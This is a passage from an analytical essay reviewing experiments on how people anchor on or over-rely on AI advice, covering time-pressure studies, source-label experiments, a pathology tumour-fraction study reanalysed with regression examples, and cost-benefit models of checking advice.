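Here s is the standard deviation of the person's errors and a is that of the machine's. If the person and the machine are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 10 points and the machine by 5, the best weight is 100 / 125, or 0.8. If the machine is typically off by 20, it is 0.2. A clerk with a weight of 0.5 could therefore be relying on the machine too little, too much or the right amount.

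Anchoring can be present even when the weight matches the benchmark. The clerk's own first answer lowers the weight and the machine's number may raise it, so the two effects could cancel out.

### Ten to twenty-five seconds

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, made one of the first direct attempts to test anchoring on AI advice. They describe their study as the first to try to reduce this anchoring by giving people more time. They reasoned from the resource-rational model, which implies that people with more time should move further from the AI's answer.

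In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education, along with a prediction from the AI, a simple statistical model. They began with 15 practice cases and learned the correct answer after each one. The researchers told them the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure.

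Participants then completed 36 test cases in four blocks, which allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each decision. The time limits came in random order, and participants could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers flipped a correct AI prediction so that participants saw wrong advice. The facts about the student tended to contradict this advice, so a person who had learned the task had good reason to disagree.

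Participants disagreed with the flipped advice 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed only about 10 percent of the time under either limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of spoken AI advice on self-diagnosis, cites the result as evidence that time constraints increase anchoring on AI advice.

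The estimate is imprecise. Each time limit covered only two flipped cases per person, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, or 1.5 to 27 points over 15 seconds.

The second experiment, with 479 people, tried to apply the finding. Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI without three of the ten facts, including weekly study time, so that participants had information the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same limits and was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The remaining groups had 18 seconds per case, 10 or 25 seconds at random, or 25 seconds per case without AI.

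| Group | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told the AI's confidence | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. If each additional second raised disagreement with wrong advice by one percentage point, people with 25 seconds should have been right about 7 points more often than people with 18, but they were right only 1.1 points more often. The cases can't have been too difficult for the extra time to help, because people without AI got 61.8 percent of them right in 25 seconds.

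Telling people that the AI was unsure made more difference than changing the time limit did. Less time didn't make people follow the AI more. When the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds agreed with it in 84 percent of cases, and people with 18 seconds agreed in 88 percent. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the uneven time limits had made the 10-second group distrust the AI.

### Anchored, or misled about the odds?

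The economist Jason Collins objects to calling any of this a bias. The researchers had told participants in the first experiment that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and practice had confirmed it, but on the test cases, including the flipped ones, it was right only 58.3 percent of the time. Collins argues that the AI's prediction is better understood as evidence, and that participants gave it the weight the researchers had told them it deserved. In his view, people who rely on information designed to deceive them aren't showing a bias by doing so.

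Whether a participant should follow the AI in a disagreement depends on how accurate they believe it is. The first experiment had no group without AI, but in the second, people working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time. If such a person and the AI make independent errors, an AI that is 85 percent accurate is right in 78 percent of their disagreements, and one that is 58.3 percent accurate is right in 46 percent. So a participant who believed the researchers should normally have followed the AI, and one who knew the AI's true accuracy should, by a narrow margin, have kept their own answer.

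A person's belief about the machine's accuracy also changes how sure they need to be before overruling it. Someone who thinks the machine is 85 percent accurate should overrule it only when their own reading of the facts makes them more than 85 percent sure. If they think it is 58.3 percent accurate, being 60 percent sure is enough.

Rastogi and colleagues have a mathematical definition of anchoring that makes the problem plain. They multiply the evidence from the AI's prediction by a weight, which is 1 for a person who follows Bayes' rule and more than 1 for a person who is anchored. Now take someone who believes the 85 percent figure and reasons perfectly. To a researcher who calculates with the AI's accuracy on the test cases, this person's weight appears to be

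ln(0.85 / 0.15) / ln(0.583 / 0.417) = 5.2

That would look like severe anchoring even in someone with no bias. Rastogi and colleagues used the rate of agreement with the AI as a proxy for the weight instead of estimating it, but that rate also rises when people have been told that the AI is better than it is.

Collins's point that a pass-or-fail answer cannot distinguish adjusting from deferring also applies to the effect of time. More time would lead both someone who adjusts and someone who defers to disagree with the AI more often. The person who adjusts would take more steps away from the AI's answer, and the person who defers unless there is a clear reason not to could read the ten facts and find such a reason.

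The deceptive claim about accuracy cannot explain why participants in the first experiment disagreed with the AI more when they had longer, because they had all heard the same claim and worked under all four time limits. But the effect may have nothing to do with the AI. On a flipped case, disagreeing with the advice is the same as giving the correct answer, and people may well predict exam results better in 25 seconds than in 10 without any advice. Attributing the improvement to a weaker anchor would require data from people working alone under each time limit.

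The finding that wrong advice does harm also holds up. In the second experiment, people with and without AI both had 25 seconds for the cases where the AI was unsure. When it was wrong, people with AI were right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for those without it, so the advice made them miss about 39 percent of the answers they would have got right. The two groups differed only in the advice and the time limits on other cases, so this is a sound estimate of the harm, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

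Collins weighs that loss against the cases where the AI was right, on which every group with AI did markedly better than people working alone. Whatever made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow correct advice less often, and overall accuracy hardly differed between groups. To match unaided people whenever the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it completely on those cases, without knowing which they were.

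Collins may go too far in rejecting the word "anchoring" as well as the word "bias". Participants could have given the AI's answer the weight an accurate adviser deserves and also stayed close to it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Neither experiment can show whether this happened, because testing it would require showing people the same answer with no reason to believe it.

### The same number under three labels

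A researcher can show three groups the same number after their first answer and tell one group that it came from an AI system, another that it came from a person, and the third that a computer drew it at random. Any movement towards the number in the third group comes from the number alone. If the other groups move further, the extra movement comes from their belief that the number is informative. Comparing the AI and person groups shows whether people respond differently to a number because they think it came from a machine.

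For example, suppose the average weight is 0.10 for the random number, 0.40 for the person's estimate and 0.45 for the AI's. In a study with only the AI group, researchers would find a weight of 0.45 and might attribute all of it to anchoring. Comparing the three groups suggests that 0.10 is the pull of the number, 0.30 is the response to advice from anyone, and only 0.05 is specific to the machine. The subtraction is approximate, because a number that people believe may also bring more supporting facts to mind than one they don't.

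In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019, *Advice taking under uncertainty*) presented the same values either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than advice, but the anchors still moved their final judgments. Whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer made no difference.

Hütter and Fiedler have some evidence that participants believed the anchors were arbitrary, which a sceptic could doubt. How far people moved their estimates was related to their confidence when they received advice, but not when they received anchors. This suggests that the people given anchors moved their estimates even though they didn't consider the numbers informative.

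Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, reached the same conclusion using a different method. In four experiments, people moved towards advice they had been told was useless, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how much people had meant to use it. The part of the movement that Schultze and colleagues attribute to anchoring was no larger for good advice than for bad. If so, the same person can use good advice too little and bad advice too much, because the pull of the number is about the same in both cases, while the best weight is high for good advice and close to zero for bad.

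These experiments are the best evidence that a machine's number can influence people who don't trust the machine. They also suggest that the number itself explains only part of how people respond to ordinary advice, since their answers moved further toward it when they thought someone had tried to answer the question.

Research comparing human and machine advice is older and more disputed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described people avoiding algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and called this algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They cite a 1998 experiment in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. A follow-up found that this preference lasted after people saw the system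 err.

Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, looked for a way to reduce algorithm aversion but could not produce it in their participants. In two preregistered studies, they gave participants identical advice under different labels and showed them that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which is when aversion should appear. Participants discounted the advice less when they thought an algorithm had produced it, alone or together with a human.

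In studies of financial decisions, the source has mattered less. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, run with Andreas Kappes, in which 138 and 578 people chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. Their pay depended on the results. Participants in the first experiment slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Yet they took advice from both to the same degree, with an average weight of 0.43. Only people with strong preferences followed their preferred adviser more. People's intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did.

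Kappes and colleagues reported the same pattern in November 2026, from three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, probably including those in the earlier two. Participants preferred human advice but moved about equally towards human and machine advice. The business forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also fits this pattern. Participants gave advice a weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI system and 0.55 when it came from a human expert, but with only 69 participants per source, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

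So when a label changes how much weight people give the same numerical advice, they tend to give more weight to advice labelled as coming from a machine, but in several experiments the label made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that people follow AI advice mainly because they think machines are special, but not against trust in general as an explanation. Anchoring would explain the equal weights of 0.43, since a number should pull people's estimates towards it whatever its source. But people might also give equal weights because they think a human and an AI are about equally good at picking investments. The investment experiments had no group that saw random numbers, so their results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

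Asking people which advisers they prefer, or how good they think the advice is, is a poor substitute for measuring how far advice moves their answers. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as coming from an expert than when it had no label. Nobody in that comparison had to act on the advice, so the ratings do not show whether the label would have changed a decision.

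Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reports a gap between trust and influence in the opposite direction from the investment studies. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is weaker evidence that trust can differ without influence differing, because people who got no advice gave similar amounts, so there may have been no influence for trust to increase. Some conversations may also have raised donations while others lowered them, which an average would hide.

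Labels work for comparing groups, but the resulting scores may not identify which individuals are prone to anchoring. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants. People who took a lot of advice on some questions tended to take a lot on others, but how strongly an anchor pulled someone on one question did not predict how strongly another anchor would pull them later. The experiments differed in other ways, and Rebholz and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison with a single procedure. For now, an employer could reasonably measure how readily each clerk takes advice, but has no good basis for calling any of them easily anchored.

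## Measuring both biases in one study of pathologists

Researchers usually count changed answers in one experiment and measure in another how far a number shifts people's estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did both with the same judgments. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells.

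Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before they test its DNA, because too few tumour cells can make a mutation look absent. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye and often disagree. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists' estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 samples. In their largest disagreement, one estimated 90 percent and the other 30 percent.

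### Two estimates, two weeks apart

Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, for the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. They could also switch on coloured dots showing which cells the AI had counted as tumour. The AI was a working cell detector, and the researchers had not planted its mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

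In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) evidently describe the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They report that the image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting negative consultations, where a correct first estimate becomes wrong after wrong advice. They counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because one common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells. They measured anchoring with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which the first estimate and the AI's figure best predict the final estimate.

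| | All images | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in points | 14.4 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI, in points | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 38 of 560 | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average final error in those cases, in points | 23.6 | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

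In another 29 cases, called positive consultations, a pathologist abandoned a wrong first answer after correct advice from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the AI improved performance but introduced a 7 percent rate of automation bias and a moderate anchoring effect. In their view, time pressure made the anchoring stronger and the automation bias more severe, but not more frequent.

### Smaller errors but more harmful switches

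The average error of the estimates fell even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. This can happen because a switch is counted only when an estimate crosses the 25 percent line, while the average error includes changes of any size.

In an image where 60 percent of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist might first estimate 85 percent, see the AI's estimate of 65, and settle on 70. The error falls from 25 points to 10, but this doesn't count as a switch because both answers are above 25 percent. On an image with a true value of 28 percent, a pathologist who moves from 30 to 24 increases the error by only two points, but the change counts as a negative consultation if the AI's estimate was below 25.

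The real negative consultations were more serious than that, with final estimates 23.6 points off on average, but there were only 38 of them. Even if all 38 first estimates had been perfect, these cases would have added 1.6 points (38 × 23.6 / 560) to the average error over all judgments. The average error fell by 2.4 points, so improvements on the other images more than made up for them.

The switches would matter more to a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold. But the two counts don't give the overall change in accuracy at the threshold, because they leave out people whose answers crossed it against the AI's advice or after they had first agreed with the AI.

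### Seven percent of what?

The 7 percent rate is 38 divided by all 560 judgments. As in the bleeding study, dividing only by the cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong would give a higher rate.

The design limits how low that rate can be. All 28 participants received the same AI figure for a given image, so each image the AI got wrong could produce at most 28 negative consultations. Since there were 38, the AI must have been on the wrong side of 25 percent for at least two images.

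| Images with the AI on the wrong side | Most possible opportunities | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

Any wrong first answers on those images would reduce the number of opportunities and raise the rate further. Rosbach and colleagues published the participants' data and details of each image, so readers can calculate the actual figure.

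They note that 7 percent falls within the 6 to 11 percent range in Goddard and colleagues' review, and suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across clinical settings. The match is weak evidence for that, because clinicians who rarely follow a poor system and clinicians who often follow a good one could both have a rate of 7 percent.

The images came from public research collections and nobody's treatment depended on the estimates, so the figure also doesn't measure the rate of harm to patients. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, nevertheless quotes a report's claim that the figure represents "real patients receiving wrong answers".

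Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide programme in which pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days for a protein that guides cancer treatment. The second time, they placed 8.6 percent of samples on a different side of the 50 percent cut-off. The task and the cut-off were different from those in Rosbach and colleagues' study, and the training may have changed some scores. But if Rosbach and colleagues' participants were even half as inconsistent, some of their estimates would have crossed the 25 percent line by chance, and a few of those would have moved to the AI's side.

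The study had no group that made both estimates without the AI. Such a group would have shown how often this happens. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* states the same limit for its own study, where comparing forecasts before and after advice cannot identify the effect of the advice without a no-advice condition.

### A positive weight with no influence

The missing group is a bigger problem for the anchoring result. Rosbach and colleagues treat the AI's weight of 0.44 as a measure of how strongly its figure influenced people's estimates. This would be reasonable if the first estimate captured everything a pathologist could see in the image, but it is only one imprecise attempt, and the pathologist makes somewhat different errors two weeks later. Because the AI's figure concerns the same image, it helps predict the second estimate even if the pathologist never sees the figure.

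We can see how large this effect could be by assuming that the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the pathologist's two unaided estimates and the AI's estimate all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. Errors of this size are realistic, because two pathologists who made them would differ by more than 20 points on about 35 percent of images, and the pair who examined the lung samples differed by that much on 37 percent.

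The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 400 for the true values and 225 for each set of errors. Each of the three figures therefore has a variance of 625. Any two of them have a covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) of 400, because the true value is all they have in common. If b is the weight of the first estimate and c is the weight of the AI's figure, the regression solves:

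625b + 400c = 400

400b + 625c = 400

b = c = 400 / 1025 = 0.39

So the AI gets a weight of 0.39, close to the 0.44 in the study, although nobody in the example has seen the AI's estimate. This happens because the pathologist's second estimate follows the true value, and two imprecise readings of an image predict that value better than one.

Real errors are unlikely to be completely fresh each time. Someone who mistakes a certain kind of inflamed cell for tumour will probably do so again two weeks later. If half of the error variance repeats in this way, the two human estimates have a covariance of 400 + 112.5 = 512.5. The equations become:

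625b + 400c = 512.5

400b + 625c = 400

The AI's weight is then about 0.20.

| | Weight of the first estimate | Weight of the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| No influence, no error repeats | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| No influence, half of the error variance repeats | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No influence, all error repeats | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rosbach and colleagues' participants, with the AI | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The AI may still have influenced the participants. In the example where half of the error variance repeats, people who moved 30 percent of the way from their new estimate to the AI's figure would produce an AI weight of 0.44. The AI's true influence could therefore be about 0.30, or larger or smaller, depending on how much of people's error repeats. Measuring that requires second estimates made without the AI.

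The problem also arises outside research on advice. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* describes how readily researchers conclude from a regression that one variable adds something beyond another. If the other variable is measured imprecisely, the regression controls for only part of what that variable is meant to capture, and the rest can appear as an effect of a different variable.

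Another analysis in the pathology study has the same weakness. Rosbach and colleagues separated the 297 cases where the AI was closer to the truth than the first estimate from the 234 where it was further away. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was not. They concluded that people relied less on poor advice but could not disregard it entirely.

Sorting the cases this way would create much of that difference by itself. Where the AI did well and the person did badly, a new estimate of the true value will tend to be closer to the AI's figure. In the example where no error repeats and nobody sees the AI's figure, the same sorting gives the AI weights of about 0.70 and 0.16.

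### The effect of the countdown

The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring under pressure. But the images with a time limit had also had one in the first round, which made participants' unaided estimates less accurate. The regression gives less weight to a less accurate first estimate and shifts some of that weight to the AI's figure. Derivations and simulations in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* suggest that such bias grows steadily as measurements become less reliable, contrary to an earlier suggestion that it might not.

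If the errors are normally distributed, the unaided errors of 13.6 and 15.3 points correspond to standard deviations of about 17 and 19. Suppose the earlier example had these standard deviations, half of the unhurried error variance repeated, and the extra error from hurrying was random. The AI's weight would then rise from 0.21 to 0.27 even though nobody had seen its figure. This increase is nearly as large as the one in the study, so the study can't show that time pressure made people rely more on the AI.

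The evidence that time pressure made automation bias more severe is also thin. The average error in negative consultations rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely. If the cases are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a 4-point decrease to a 21-point increase. The averages also measure how wrong the final estimates were, not how much error the advice added. If a pathologist was already 15 points off before the advice, but on the correct side of the line, that error would be counted in the average.

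Time pressure could still have changed the frequency, even though there were 19 cases in each condition. With so few cases, it could have raised the rate from 7 percent to about 11 percent, or lowered it to about 3 percent. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

### One score for both biases

To study the effects of time pressure, experience and confidence, Rosbach and colleagues used a single reliance score. It is a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

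reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

They describe the score as a proxy for both automation bias and anchoring, since people who show either tend to give final answers closer to the machine's. A high score therefore does not distinguish between them.

The researchers point out that the score also does not reflect the direction in which people move. A pathologist who starts at 30, sees the AI's figure of 60 and drops to 15 gets a score of 15 / (45 + 15) = 0.25, despite moving away from the advice. A pathologist whose first estimate matches the AI's and who then changes to any other figure gets 0.5.

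Any inconsistency between the two estimates therefore counts as reliance. In the example where nobody sees the AI and no error repeats, the average score is exactly 0.5, because the second estimate is typically as far from the first as from the AI's figure. If half of the error variance repeats, the average is about 0.44. The participants averaged 0.51, which Rosbach and colleagues read as moderate anchoring.

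Scores were 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience. More experienced participants may have trusted their own judgment more, as the researchers suggest, but they would also score lower if their estimates were more consistent from one round to the next. Participants who felt more confident in their aided estimates had higher scores. They rated their confidence after answering, so adopting the AI's figure may have made them more confident.

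The measures of automation bias and anchoring can also pick up the same behaviour. For example, a pathologist might estimate 30 percent for an image whose true value is 28, see the AI's estimate of 10, and settle on 20. Moving halfway looks like anchoring, and ending on the wrong side of the 25 percent threshold makes it a negative consultation. If the AI's estimate had been 26 and the pathologist had copied it without looking at the image, the answer would have been counted as correct and shown no sign of automation bias. The count of negative consultations depends on where the threshold lies, whereas the definition of automation bias concerns whether people look for information themselves. The coloured dots add a further difficulty, because a pathologist who checked them against the cells and then moved towards the AI's estimate was using evidence.

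In their 2024 paper, Rosbach and colleagues interpreted what appear to be the same 560 aided estimates in a third way, as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They argued this because the AI's weight was 0.60 when its figure was close to the person's own mistaken estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. But the 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

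### Which findings hold up

Rosbach and colleagues list several limits of their study. The sample was small and came from their professional network. Participants saw no clinical history and no other views of the tissue, which may have made them less careful than at work. The dots and example cells may have increased their trust in the AI. A countdown on each image is unlike the pressure of a large caseload. The size of both biases also depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. In their review of methods, the researchers warn that regression weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser use the same information, as they did here. Rosbach and colleagues do not list the lack of an unaided second round as a limit.

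The improvement in accuracy is the most secure result. Practice could explain part of it, but a larger study of the same task also found an improvement. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023) asked 69 pathologists to estimate the tumor cell fraction in ten images, first alone and then with an AI. The pathologists changed 69 percent of their estimates, and 71 percent of those changes brought the estimate closer to the true value.

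That study had no unaided second round either, but it gives better evidence that the AI influenced people. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for an image shrank from 52 points to 28. A second look alone is unlikely to bring 69 people's estimates so much closer together. Frei and colleagues used a more accurate AI, which was off by only about 4 points on average, so a system with larger errors may influence people to a different degree. On the two images where the AI was off by more than 6 points, the pathologists' average estimate moved slightly away from the truth.

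In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 38 correct judgments became wrong after wrong advice, although the AI may not have caused all of them. The strength of the anchoring and the effects of time pressure remain uncertain. Even if the whole weight of 0.44 came from the AI's influence, that would not show that people relied on the AI too much. The AI's figure was closer to the truth than the first estimate more often than it was further away, so giving it nearly half the weight may have been about right.

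## Testing whether people follow advice to save effort

A pathologist who copies an AI's figure without looking at the cells saves effort, but this may be a sensible choice. Checking takes time, good systems are usually right, and a check can miss an error. The cognitive miser hypothesis implies that people skip checks worth making, not just that they dislike effort. Testing it therefore requires a rule for when a check is worth making.

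### When checking pays

A check pays if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check finds 60 percent of errors, and an uncorrected error does 100 units of harm. A check then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 4 units of harm, skipping the check is sensible. If the advice is wrong 15 percent of the time, the check prevents 9 units, and skipping it is a mistake. The two choices are equally good at an error rate of 4 / (0.6 × 100), or about 6.7 percent.

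| Advice is wrong | Check finds the error | Average saving | Worth 4 units of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3 | No |
| 15% | 60% | 9 | Yes |
| 15% | 20% | 3 | No |
| 5% | 100% | 5 | Yes |

A check can also do harm by leading someone to reject correct advice. Suppose this happens for 5 percent of correct advice and does as much damage as accepting an error. With the machine that errs 15 percent of the time, these rejections add an average of 0.85 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.25 units of damage per check. The check then prevents a net of only 4.75 units and is barely worth making.

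Skipping a check supports the miser hypothesis only if the check was worth the effort. Such cases are hard to identify, partly because people who underestimate how often a machine errs may also skip worthwhile checks. That is overtrust rather than miserliness, so researchers need to tell participants the error rate or ask them to estimate it.

Researchers also cannot see how demanding a person finds a minute of concentration, and if they infer it from behaviour, every skipped check will look sensible. Most experiments use an easier test, which changes how much effort checking takes and measures whether behaviour changes too. If it does, the result shows that effort matters to people, but not that their choices are unreasonable, because effort would also matter to a perfectly sensible person.

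### Putting a price on effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took far more effort than reading the explanation, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Simpler explanations helped more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

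Researchers can't directly observe how burdensome people find mental effort, so the last of the five studies adapted a method that measures this by how much money people will give up to avoid the effort. People valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the mazes were hard.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their results could also support the miser hypothesis, because people checked less when checking was harder. The results show that people respond to effort and rewards, but choosing between the two readings would require testing whether people skip checks that are worth more to them than the effort.

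An easier-to-read explanation reduces the effort of checking, but it does not always make the check more likely to succeed. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the reverse of the pattern in the mazes. "Hard" probably means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall. When a decision is hard because people lack the knowledge to make it, they may be unable to tell whether the explanation is any good.

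Some checks have almost no chance of finding an error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87 percent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet over-reliance persisted. Some participants verified the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, and a researcher who only counted checks would record them as careful.

People may also find an error and leave it alone. *Rationally Irrational* (Sirota, Juanchich and Holford, 2023) studied this without AI in five experiments, in which 5,908 people solved reasoning puzzles and then got a second chance at them. The researchers predicted behaviour with a formula much like the checking rule, in which people weigh the value of a right answer and their chance of reaching it against the effort required. Rewards made people correct more of their errors, and added costs made them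 correct fewer.

In two of the experiments, Sirota and colleagues explained to participants why their answers were wrong, then let them choose between the correct answer and their original one, which was the default. Participants no longer had to find the error or the correct answer themselves, but they still made fewer corrections when a cost was added. So a wrong final answer does not prove that a person missed the error.

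### An extra box to fill in

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how a similar demand for extra effort affects people's use of AI advice. They recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from the table, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand. A random half of the participants only had to give this verdict. The other half also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

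The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to enter corrections accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI.

Beck and colleagues conclude that the extra work reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept errors. People did accept more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy rose by two percentage points over seven tables, or 0.14 of a table per person. Since people accepted more of the four wrong figures, this gain must have come from the three right ones, where the rate of mistaken rejections must have fallen by at least 0.14 / 3, or about 5 percentage points. People became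 more willing to accept the AI's figures in general, and on these tables that did not make them less accurate.

The extra box also raised the cost of correcting an error, not the cost of finding one. In the checking rule, it reduces the benefit of a successful check:

chance of error × chance of finding it × (loss − cost of correcting) > cost of the check

If an error is 100 times worse than the effort of entering a number, the box should hardly affect whether people check. It should have a large effect on people who lose almost nothing by accepting an error, which was probably true of these participants.

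The box for entering corrections may even have made some people check more carefully, because they had to find the correct value before they could enter it. Some may then have discovered that the AI was right, which would reduce mistaken rejections without saving effort. Beck and colleagues' results do not distinguish this from the simpler possibility that people marked figures as correct to avoid typing.

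Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence against effort-saving, because the average participant could expect only 7.5 pence for about nine minutes spent on the tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already trying as hard as they could.

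The chance of finding an error depended on its type. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 percent of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. With an error rate of 5 percent and a loss of 100 units per missed error, a check for wrong digits saves 4.1 units on average, while a check against the definitions saves 1.6. People may therefore skip a check against the definitions because they know it is unlikely to succeed, rather than to save effort.

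Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex. People who viewed AI and automation more favourably accepted more wrong figures, even after adjustment for time spent. About 1,200 participants had answered the attitude questions a week earlier, so the task cannot have shaped those answers, though it might have in Skitka's flight simulator. Later answers did not depend on whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. No group did the task without AI, so the experiment does not show how many errors the advice caused.

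Online workers' pay and interests may also affect how much automation bias researchers find. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, while all four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts also know more, so their checks succeed more often, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

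### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its questions suggest a quick wrong answer, but people can check their answers without special knowledge. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents. Most readers think of ten cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

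In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could ask the chatbot GPT-4o for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

| | Opened the chatbot | Followed its answer once opened | Solved the puzzle |
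|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

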